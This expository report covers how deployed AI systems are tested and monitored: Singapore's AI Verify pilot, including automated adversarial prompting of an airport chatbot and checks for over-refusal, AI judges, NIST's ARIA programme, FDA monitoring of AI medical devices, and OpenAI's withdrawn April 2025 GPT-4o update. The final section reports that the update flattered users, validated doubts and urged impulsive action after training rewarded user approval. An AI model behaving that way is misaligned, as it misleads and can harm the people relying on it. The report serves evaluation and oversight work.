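The hospital also doubted the automatic score it had been using to judge the summaries. Scores of this kind may give every fact equal weight. A summary with seven of the eight facts right would then score 88%, even if the wrong fact was the number of polyps and that mistake made the whole summary useless.

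SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the application on about 100 anonymised past reports for which hospital experts had supplied the correct facts and recommendations. It compared the application's facts and recommendations with the experts'. It also turned the guidelines into a computer program that works out which recommendation follows from a given set of facts. No AI model judged the answers. The two teams together spent about 30 hours on the work.

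The scores are confidential, but the AI Verify Foundation published some of what the testers learned. In some cases the application got a fact wrong but the recommendation right, so testers who looked only at recommendations could easily miss the error. Suppose the guidelines call for an early return if a patient has either many polyps or one large one. An application that misreads the size of the large polyp will still give the right date to a patient who also has many polyps, but it will give the wrong date to a patient who has only the large one.

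The test had faults too. SoftServe's program did not cover some unusual cases, and 100 reports can't represent all the ways doctors write. If the application gave the right recommendation for 95 of 100 reports, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The case study mentions a sample of 1,000 reports for future work. If the application got 950 of those right, the range would narrow to about 93% to 96%.

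### An airport's chatbot

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. One of the two firms that tested it, PRISM Eval of Paris, sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts to try to elicit harmful content, such as hate speech or help with illegal activities. Its software revised the attacks based on the chatbot's replies, and an AI judge graded each reply from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information). PRISM Eval measured the average number of steps it took to get a harmful reply. There is no agreed number of steps that a public chatbot should withstand, so the airport had to judge the result by its own standards.

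Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated more ordinary conversations. It looked for hallucinations, toxic language and over-refusal, meaning declining a question the chatbot has the information to answer. Over-refusal belongs in the test because a chatbot could avoid hallucinating by refusing every question.

Guardrails AI's software wrote about 100 conversations for each topic, using the airport's knowledge base, the documents AskMax answers from. It then sent them to a copy of the system. One automated judge split each answer into separate claims and checked whether the knowledge base supported each one. A public toxicity detector checked the language, and a third judge identified unnecessary refusals. The team adjusted the judges over three or four rounds until their verdicts matched what the airport wanted, and people reviewed a sample of the verdicts from every topic.

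The AI Verify Foundation reports that patterns in the early conversations led the team to change its priorities partway through, but it gives no failure rates. The method can also miss errors in the knowledge base, which supplied both the questions and the expected answers. If the knowledge base lists a restaurant that has closed, AskMax can send a traveller there and still pass. The test would also leave out questions about things the airport never documented. A sample of real travellers' questions, checked by airport staff, would help with both problems.

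### An assistant for money-laundering investigators

Tookitaki sells software that alerts banks to possible money laundering. Its FinMate assistant writes a summary of each alert and answers investigators' questions. A wrong name or amount could lead an investigator to clear a criminal or report an innocent customer.

Resaro, the tester, had no access to real client data, so it created artificial alerts with known facts. It tested 400 summaries: 200 from English alerts, 100 from Mandarin alerts and 100 from alerts it had corrupted with typos, missing values or impossible entries such as negative ages. It also put 300 questions to the chatbot, including attempts to get other customers' personal information.

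The main metrics were precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, and recall, the share of required facts that the summary states correctly. If an alert has ten key facts and FinMate's summary states eight, seven of them correctly, precision is 7/8, or 88%, and recall is 7/10, or 70%. A tester should report both, because an investigator can check a doubtful statement against the record but may never notice a missing fact.

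A language model extracted the facts from each summary, and simpler software compared them with the correct ones. FinMate did not present facts in a consistent format, so Resaro had to write special programs to find them. The AI Verify Foundation lists mostly practical lessons from the exercise, such as building detailed logging into a system from the start so that outsiders can trace its errors. The foundation does not publish FinMate's precision or recall.

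### Choosing risks and finding test data

The pilot's participants chose which risks to test for in two ways. Standard Chartered and its tester, PwC, started with a comprehensive list of AI risks and rated how much each mattered. Changi Airport started with what mattered to the airport and its passengers. Starting from a list makes the choice easier to defend to a regulator, but the airport's approach is usually quicker. Most deployers were mainly concerned about inaccurate or incomplete output.

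Finding suitable test data was a major difficulty in 13 of the 17 cases. Standard benchmarks were little help for testing answers to questions about one company's documents. Past records needed new labels from experts, and some applications had no records at all. Testers therefore often simulated data, which let them try unusual situations easily. However, as with AIUC-1's adversarial tests, the failure rate on simulated data does not show how often the application will fail in normal use.

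Finding rare failures also takes more tests than the pilot's advice suggests. To have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 independent trials, not the roughly 10,000 prompts that Guardrails AI gives in the main report and IMDA later repeated in its own guidance. With 10,000 trials, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred trials, so they could measure common faults but had little chance of finding rare ones.

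The foundation also recommends testing inside the application, as SoftServe did when it checked the facts behind each recommendation. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a similar test for Singapore Airlines. Resaro first checked the final answers, then separately checked how well the system retrieved documents and combined them. Rewriting the model's instructions won't help if the model never received the right document.

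### AI models as judges

Experts can't read tens of thousands of answers, so testers often use another language model to grade them. In the pilot, 13 or 14 of the 17 tests used such a judge (the foundation's table and text give different numbers). Testers might instruct the judge to check whether an answer is polite, complete or faithful to a source. PwC points out that an AI judge is fast, doesn't get tired and can keep grading answers after launch.

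The judge can also be wrong, and its errors matter most when the application makes few mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong. The judge flags 90% of the wrong answers, or 18, but also 5% of the 980 right ones, or 49. The measured error rate is then 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. Nearly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms because right answers far outnumber wrong ones, and most of the sepsis model's alerts were false for the same reason.

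Testers who know the judge's own error rates can correct the result:

**true error rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

In the example, (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%. If experts label 200 random answers, they will find only about four wrong ones, too few to estimate the detection rate. They should instead label many of the answers the judge flagged, plus a random sample of the others, and weight the two groups by their size.

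Ambiguous instructions cause a different problem. "Faithful" can mean that the source supports an answer or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If AskMax answers that a lounge has showers and the knowledge base doesn't mention them, the answer fails under the first definition and passes under the second. An AI judge may also score longer answers higher, grade the same answer differently on different days, or favour a model from its own family. PwC says it has not seen such favouritism in its own tests.

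Where the right answer is a number, a date or an item on a list, ordinary software can check it more cheaply and consistently than an AI judge. People still have to check the judge. In *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, published by Singapore's Economic Development Board, the foundation's Shameek Kundu said in 2025 that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". Models have improved greatly since then, but a tester can find out how good a particular judge is at a particular task only by comparing its judgments with those of experts.

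### The starter kit and the sandbox

IMDA published a draft testing guide alongside the pilot's results and consulted more than 60 companies on it. Version 1.0, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), appeared in January. The draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts, and version 1.0 added bias in decisions. The guide is voluntary and sets no universal pass mark. It lists public benchmarks for common needs, although several, including one on Singapore's law, were still in development at publication. Guidance on AI agents is also still to come.

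The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), it connects deployers with testers for up to three months, and each project ends with a published case study or report. Participants don't get regulatory approval. Each application must add something new to what the organisers know, which could exclude a company whose chatbot resembles those already tested.

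### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST's programme is called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), and the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses preset prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for ordinary purposes, which is meant to show what content users encounter, how often that content helps or harms them, and which users it affects.

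*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on NIST's pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST invented three harmless tasks to stand in for serious risks. In the first, an application must discuss television series without revealing the plot, which stands in for protecting private or dangerous information. In the second, it must plan meals that respect allergies, which represents the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. In the third, it must plan a trip, which tests whether it confidently states falsehoods.

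For the television task, one preset prompt asked about the plot of *Friends* without spoilers for anything after season 4, episode 22. Red teamers tried to extract spoilers, or to make the application withhold information it was allowed to give, which also counted as a violation. Field testers asked about series that interested them and then filled in a questionnaire, which included questions about whether they trusted the application and whether they would now watch the show.

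Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations. In their first judgements they found a violation 185 times, found none 445 times and could not decide 111 times. A calibrated set of judgements contained 49 violations and 218 cases with none. Excluding undecided cases, the violation rate was 29% before calibration and 18% after, so the human judges needed checking as well. The conversations include those in which red teamers were trying to cause a violation, so neither rate is an estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter one.

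NIST combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10, called the Contextual Robustness Index, in which higher numbers mean more risk. The calculation works upwards through a tree. At the bottom are individual questions, such as whether a conversation broke a rule. The next level summarises the annotators' answers and the testers' own answers separately. For the television application in field testing, the annotators' answers came to 3.58 and the users' to 5.00, and the average of the two, 4.29, is the field-testing score. NIST (2025) published three example trees:

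| | Trip planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In all three cases the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. This is a cautious choice, because averaging would have given the meal planner 4.2 and hidden its poor result in model testing.

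Results can differ considerably between levels. The meal planner did badly on preset prompts but fairly well with people planning their own meals. The television application did better on preset prompts than with users, mostly because of the users' ratings. These differences support testing at more than one level, but the evidence is limited. NIST used only eight preset prompts for meals and three for television, published no margins of error, and warns against comparing the three applications because each had a different task. The example trees also cover only validity and reliability, whereas Fenwick's *NIST Releases Overview of Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* describes an index with ten dimensions.

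NIST has since turned to helping organisations design their own tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft open for comment until October, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's goals. In September, NIST followed it with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

### From a use to a test plan

IMDA divides testing into three steps: identifying risks, testing for them and assessing the results. The following procedure is based on these steps and the lessons of the pilot, and uses the hypothetical bank's chatbot as an example.

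1. List what people will use the application for and who could suffer if it fails. Customers will ask the chatbot about fees, mortgages and stolen cards. A wrong answer about a stolen card could cost someone their savings within hours.
2. Turn each serious risk into an observable failure. "Inaccuracy" is too vague to test, but a tester can check whether the chatbot quotes a fee that differs from the current price list.
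3. Set the pass marks before seeing any results. Some should be absolute, such as no failures on the stolen-card questions. For others, the bank can compare the chatbot with its call-centre staff or with the previous version. It should set a limit for each topic, so that a good overall result can't hide a problem with mortgages again.
4. Collect the questions. The bank can take most from call-centre records, ask staff for difficult ones, and add simulated questions with typing errors or missing details. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. With 6 errors in 50 mortgage questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. With 24 in 200, the range is 8% to 17%.
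5. Decide who marks the answers. Software can check fees, and an AI judge can check tone and completeness. Mortgage advisers should mark enough answers themselves to measure the judge's errors.
6. Choose points inside the system to check, such as whether the chatbot retrieved the right price list.
7. Run a small trial first, because a fault in the marking can look like a fault in the chatbot. Then run the full test and repeat at least part of it, since the chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time.
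8. Read the failures, not just the scores. If the bank then decides to change a pass mark, it should record the reason. It should also list the events that will trigger a new test, such as a new model, new instructions or a change in the questions customers ask.

Tests with simulated customers can't show how people react to the answers. A bank could follow NIST's example and ask 50 customers to use the chatbot for a real question, then find out what they understood and what they would do next.

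### The cost of testing

Most projects in the Singapore pilot took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Labour was the main expense. Tookitaki and Resaro together spent about 150 hours on their project and 290 Singapore dollars on computing. At a hypothetical 200 dollars an hour, the labour would have cost 30,000 dollars, about 100 times as much as the computing. A large bank can easily afford this, but it may be more than a small firm paid for its chatbot.

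The usual reply is to match the test to the risk. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), describes test modules that teams choose from according to the system, its use and the level of risk. IMDA similarly allows a company with little money to run part of a benchmark. A shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours could test it with 50 questions and an afternoon of staff time.

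It is harder to keep down the cost of repeated testing, because experts have to update the answer key when the facts change. The pilot's participants found that organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time testing needs. The deployer can, however, reuse the questions and software setup, which account for much of the work in a first test. Cost is therefore a stronger objection to repeatedly testing a low-risk application that changes every month than to testing a high-risk application once.

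### Comparing results between sites

When every deployer chooses its own risks, questions and pass marks, a score of 95% at one hospital may reflect an easier test than a score of 90% at another. Yifan Jia of AIDX, a testing firm in the pilot, called for standards that would make results from different tools and vendors comparable. ARIA, by contrast, could make scores less comparable. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that agencies and industries will be able to adjust future scores to their own tolerance for risk.

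Some differences between sites are real and useful to know about, as the sepsis model showed, but they are hard to separate from differences in the test. Hospitals that use the same summariser could share a core of 100 reports, with the same answer key and marking method, then add cases of their own. The shared cases would allow comparison between hospitals, and the added cases would show how well the application works on each hospital's reports. IMDA's planned benchmarks could provide the common core for some uses, and NIST (2025) has outlined a standard to help people design tests for particular systems.

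Participants in the pilot also wanted two testers to reach the same result on the same system, but the pilot provides little evidence of whether they would. Two firms tested the airport's chatbot, but they looked mostly at different risks and published no scores. Giving several testers the same application and instructions would be an inexpensive way to find out.

### Who picks the tester and who sees the results

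Deployers in the pilot could choose their tester and decided which risks to test. A company that suspects its chatbot leaks data could have it tested only for politeness. Testers who want repeat business may also be lenient, as may the auditors in AIUC-1.

In the pilot this probably did little harm. Participants received no certificate, and IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so a deployer gained little from flattering results. A deployer that wants to show its results to customers has more to gain. In that case, the foundation could match every deployer with a tester, as it did for some in the pilot, and require a written reason for leaving out any major risk. Participants also asked for testers to be accredited.

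The published case studies describe methods and lessons in detail but almost never say how well an application did, so readers can't tell whether the applications were good or whether the tests predicted how they would perform in use. Three of the 17 deployers are unnamed. The companies can still advertise that they took part. Tookitaki's *How Initiatives Like AI Verify Make AI-Governance & Validation Protocols Integral* says the programme ensures that "every AI-generated output is grounded in verifiable, auditable facts". A test of 400 summaries and 300 questions could not establish that about every output, even with perfect scores.

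The organisers can reply that they wanted to learn how to test, and that fewer companies would have volunteered if required to publish their failures. Detailed results could also help attackers. These are good reasons to withhold the test questions and the successful attacks, but the sandbox could still publish each pass mark, the date the deployer set it, the number of trials and whether the application passed.

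## Monitoring AI medical devices after clearance in the United States

The trials in Singapore and at NIST examined each application for only a few weeks. Medicine has the longest record of monitoring products after they go on sale. For decades, American makers of medical devices have had to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same rules to AI devices, although it developed them for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

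### How AI devices reach the market

Nearly all AI devices enter the American market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but it doesn't have to run a prospective trial, in which researchers follow patients from the moment they start using the device. If no comparable device exists, the maker can use the De Novo route and show that its device is safe and effective. Other makers can then claim equivalence to that device, and later ones can claim equivalence to theirs, so a gap in the evidence for an early device can carry over to the devices that follow.

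Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical journals for every AI device on the FDA's list in December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had tested three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Such a search can miss trials that don't name the device, and a program that only measures an organ may not need an outcome trial. Even so, for most devices the first good evidence of how they affect patients has to come from use after clearance. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the number of authorised devices had passed 1,600 by December 2026.

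### Updating a model within agreed limits

A maker that wants to change a cleared device significantly normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA. That requirement suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its developer may want to retrain every few months, so the FDA lets makers include a predetermined change control plan in their original submission. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the rest of the submission. The maker can then introduce the authorised changes without a new submission for each one, according to Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta*. The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans in August 2025.

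The plan for a hypothetical program that flags chest X-rays for possible lung cancer might let the maker retrain the program once a year on images from new scanners. Each new version would have to detect at least 90% of the cancers in a set of X-rays kept out of training and flag no more than 10% of the patients without cancer. The maker could release any version that passed. If the maker wanted the program to read children's X-rays, it would have to apply to the FDA again, because the plan covers only adults.

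If the plan instead allowed each version to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than its predecessor, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 85% over five updates without breaching the plan. Measuring the allowed drop from the version the FDA first authorised would prevent this. The maker also needs fresh test images from time to time, because repeatedly picking the version that scores best on the same images produces an inflated score.

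### Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions

A change control plan covers the manufacturer's changes to the model. For problems that arise in use, the FDA relies mainly on reports from manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the reporting rules in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries involving its device, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, but only five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

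Babic and colleagues found 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 for 823 cleared AI devices. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounted for 594 of them (63%). They also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this doesn't match their own table, in which the four largest product codes have 776 reports (82%).

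A device with many reports isn't necessarily dangerous. Many reports about the glucose monitor described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip, and its maker may have been more conscientious about reporting than others. A patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Researchers also can't calculate the rate of reports per use from MAUDE, because nobody records how often people use each device. If one device has 275 reports from ten million uses and another has two reports from 1,000 uses, the second has about 70 times as many reports per use.

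The reports often omit basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, so the FDA could not use them to tell whether failures were concentrated in one hospital. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Event classifications were also unreliable. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither linked the death to the device. In another case, a HeartFlow heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst.

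Better forms would fix some of this, but MAUDE collects reports of single events, and many faults in AI appear only across a group of patients. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% risk still has a one-in-five chance of being healthy. The fault is obvious only to someone who looks at all 100. The same is true of a program that makes more errors with one ethnic group than another. Nor does anyone have to report a program that doctors ignore because they find it useless.

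The categories are also crude. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a newer study, sorted MAUDE reports up to August 2024 into 27 top-level types of device problem, only one of which specifically covers software, including AI. A program that crashes and one that has slowly lost accuracy can therefore end up in the same category.

Babic and colleagues suggest that makers should tell the FDA every quarter about significant updates to the training data and changes in the conditions of use. That would fill a gap, but a maker may never learn of some changes, such as a hospital starting to use its program on different patients, and so could not report them.

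### Recalls

Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than adverse event reports, because the maker has acted on a problem. In a recall, the maker may take the device back or correct it where it is, for instance with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. These 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, of which 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

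Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research reported for all 510(k) devices. Still, 96.6% of devices had no recall in their first year. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If makers recalled 4% of validated devices, this odds ratio would mean that they recalled about 10% of the others. The researchers adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but an observational study can't show that validation prevented recalls, because careful companies may both validate their devices and build better ones.

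Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. The companies may also sell more units and employ more people to look for faults, so some of their recalls may reflect good monitoring. The study relied on public summaries, so it would miss validation that a maker never described. It also left out software fixes that nobody labelled as recalls, such as a quiet correction for drift.

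### Choosing a reference period and checking inputs

Adverse event reports and recalls are unlikely to reveal a slow loss of accuracy at one hospital. To detect it, someone has to compare the X-ray program's recent inputs and results with earlier ones, even if the hospital tested the program on its own patients and found it satisfactory before switching it on.

A hospital monitoring an AI program that reads X-rays begins by choosing a reference period, perhaps the first three months of use. It records the patients' ages, the scanners that took the images, how often the program flagged an X-ray and how often it was right. If those months were unusual, say because of a flu epidemic, later normal months will look like a change. The hospital should not replace the reference period every quarter, because a gradual decline would then never show up.

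Next come the input checks, which can run every day because nobody needs to know yet who has cancer. Software counts missing data and unreadable images, notes any new type of scanner, and compares the current mix of patients with the reference period. A common measure for this comparison is the population stability index, which lenders use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. The hospital divides patients into groups, such as age bands. If *p* is a group's share of patients now and *q* its share in the reference period, then:

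**population stability index = sum over all groups of (p − q) ln(p/q)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. No term can be negative, because *p* − *q* and ln(*p*/*q*) always have the same sign, so a rise in one group can't cancel out a fall in another.

Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 45%, and the share of younger patients falls from 70% to 55%. The older group contributes 0.15 × ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.061 to the population stability index, and the younger group contributes −0.15 × ln(0.55/0.70) = 0.036, for a total of 0.097. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 counts as stable, 0.10 to 0.25 as a moderate change worth investigating, and anything higher as a large change. The index is therefore just below the level that would prompt an investigation, even though the share of older patients has grown by half.

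The rule of thumb also does not account for the number of patients. With *k* groups and *n* current patients, chance alone produces an average index of about (*k* − 1)/*n* if the reference period has far more patients. A small hospital that sorts 100 patients into ten age bands would therefore average an index of about 0.09 even if nothing had changed, and would often get a false alarm. With 2,000 patients, the average would be less than 0.005.

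### Why a stable index does not prove stable accuracy

Babic and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, a change in patients' characteristics, from concept drift, a change in how those characteristics relate to the illness. The stability index can detect covariate shift in whatever the hospital chose to measure, but it can't detect concept drift. Suppose a new infection leaves shadows on the lungs that look like tumours. If the patients' ages and the scanners stay the same, the index for each will stay at zero while the program raises more false alarms.

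Hospitals can also miss some covariate shift because they usually calculate a separate index for each characteristic. If most smokers used to be young and are now old, the shares of smokers and of older patients may both be unchanged, even though the program is now analyzing X-rays from a different population.

An index can also raise an alarm when accuracy has hardly changed. Suppose the program detects 90% of cancers in younger patients and 88% in older ones, and the older group's share of cancers rises from 30% to 45%. Overall sensitivity falls only from 89.4% to 89.1%.

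### Delayed outcomes and alarm thresholds

The hospital needs patient outcomes to tell whether the program's accuracy has changed, and these arrive late. A scan or biopsy may show within weeks whether a flagged X-ray was a cancer, but a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more. To estimate missed cancers sooner, the hospital has to ask radiologists to reread a random sample of the unflagged X-rays. When it later calculates the final figures, it should allow the same follow-up time for every patient. Otherwise the latest months will look too good, because some of the missed cancers will not have been found yet.

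The hospital should set its alarm threshold in advance. Suppose the program normally detects 90% of cancers and the hospital has 50 confirmed cases a quarter. The hospital might sound the alarm if the program misses ten or more. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 40 quarters, which is tolerable. But if the detection rate dropped to 80%, the alarm would sound in only 56% of quarters, so the hospital could go half a year without noticing that the program was missing twice as many cancers.

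If four such hospitals pooled their 200 cases and set the alarm at 30 misses, they would detect the same drop about 97% of the time, with fewer false alarms. The gain depends on the drop occurring at all four, as it might after a bad update. If a new scanner caused a drop at only one hospital, the pooled figures could hide it, as they can in New York's bias audits.

### Investigation and action

After an alarm, it makes sense to check for simple causes first, such as a new version from the maker or a technician's change to a scanner's settings. If these don't explain the alarm, radiologists can read the missed cases and check whether they involve a particular kind of patient. Depending on the cause, the hospital might repair a data feed, ask the maker to retrain the program, stop using it for some patients, or switch it off.

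In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety non-profit ECRI, urges hospitals to decide, before they introduce an AI tool, who will have the power to switch it off. One person may need authority to override a single result, another to suspend the tool across a department, and someone has to decide when it is safe to use again. Schabacker also doubts that a human reviewer offers much protection by default. A radiologist may glance at every image the tool has analysed, but the hospital won't know whether this catches serious errors unless it checks.

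### Alerts that prevent what they predict

When staff act on a model's warnings, patient outcomes can make the model look less accurate than it is. For example, an alert might flag ward patients who are likely to have a cardiac arrest within a day. Of 100 patients flagged, 40 would have an arrest without treatment, but nurses respond in time to prevent 30 of these. The records then show ten arrests after 100 alerts, so the alert appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%. If the nurses had ignored the alert, it would have appeared more accurate, but 30 more patients would have had an arrest.

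A model retrained on these records would learn that patients like these seldom have an arrest, and might stop flagging them. The opposite bias can also occur, as when alerts from the sepsis model prompt the tests that researchers use to identify sepsis.

One remedy is to introduce the alert on one ward at a time, in random order, and compare wards with and without it. The comparison ends once every ward has the alert. Withholding it from a few patients at random would give a continuing comparison, but that is hard to defend once staff believe the alert saves lives. Hospitals can at least record what staff did after each alert, so that a prevented arrest doesn't automatically count as a false alarm.

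### The FDA's questions about monitoring

In November 2024, the FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed how to evaluate AI devices in real use. The agency followed up with a *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which acknowledged that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked hospitals and device makers what they measure, where they get their data, what leads them to investigate and how they respond when performance declines. The request proposed no new rules, and the comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

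In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive notes that most authorised AI devices don't use generative AI yet. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper describes three ways to monitor a device after release: repeating benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of its output, and watching for drift.

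These methods catch different faults. Rerunning a benchmark can reveal a change in the model, for instance after another company updates the language model inside the device, but not a change in the patients, since the test cases stay the same. Clinicians who review real output can notice either kind of change, but they can't read enough of it to catch rare errors reliably.

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. There is a reasonable case for this, because nobody can test every question that patients might ask an open-ended system. But patients would bear the extra risk, and monitoring would have to work much better than the current reports do. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the agency has offered this trade before but been reluctant to go through with it, and that the monitoring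 ideas may require new legal powers. Lee and colleagues propose a clearance that expires unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would at least give makers a strong reason to collect it.

The discussion paper is not binding. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft of its more general guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, but it has yet to finish that guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists the final version among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

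### A national monitoring project

The most concrete step so far is a contract that ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December, under which it will monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil describes a nationwide surveillance system that will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. In Schabacker's own, more modest account, ECRI will help develop a way to evaluate devices and is looking for hospitals to take part. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so results will take some time.

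The project could supply much of what MAUDE lacks, including the number of patients and the place where a fault occurred. It could also detect a bad update sooner than any single hospital, because it would combine results from several hospitals. However, the hospitals that volunteer probably already monitor their tools well. If so, the dashboards would make the average hospital's results look better than they are.

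### The cost to hospitals

The discussion paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with a possible role for hospitals and others. Hospitals worry about how large that role will be. In comments to the FDA reported by 24x7, the American Hospital Association says monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and points to disparities between hospitals. It also wants new standards to apply only to tools that legally count as medical devices, so that low-risk software doesn't divert attention from tools used in diagnosis and treatment.

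The concern seems reasonable, based on a rough calculation. If clinicians spend ten minutes reviewing each of 200 cases a quarter for one tool, the work takes about 33 hours. A hospital with 20 tools would need about 670 hours a quarter, which is more than one full-time clinician works. A large teaching hospital could spare that time, but many rural hospitals could not.

The argument for local monitoring is that some faults affect only certain hospitals. The sepsis model did much worse at some hospitals than at others in the same network, and a national average would have hidden the difference. Manufacturers also rarely know what happened to the patients. The hospital has that information in its records, and it also knows about local changes, such as a new scanner, that may affect how the device performs.

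Manufacturers and hospitals can divide the work according to the data each holds. Manufacturers can run the input checks for all their customers and warn a hospital when its patients start to differ from those in the original tests. Hospitals would then review outcomes only for tools that could seriously harm someone. If four of the 20 tools fall into that group, a hospital's work drops from 670 hours a quarter to about 130. Small hospitals would still have too few cases to detect any but the largest changes, so they would need to pool results with hospitals that have similar patients and equipment.

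## GPT-4o's withdrawn update and the monitoring of general-purpose AI

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to monitor than a hospital's X-ray program. The hospital knows what its program is for and can eventually check the findings against biopsies. People use a chatbot to debug code, plan a wedding or decide whether to leave a job, and often no later result shows whether the answer was good. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in the company's tests and user trials, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

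### Five days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT then ran on. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

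OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, at a time when many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so even a brief fault could reach many people. Neither explanation gives the number of conversations affected or mentions whether anyone came to harm.

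### How training came to reward flattery

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

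The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

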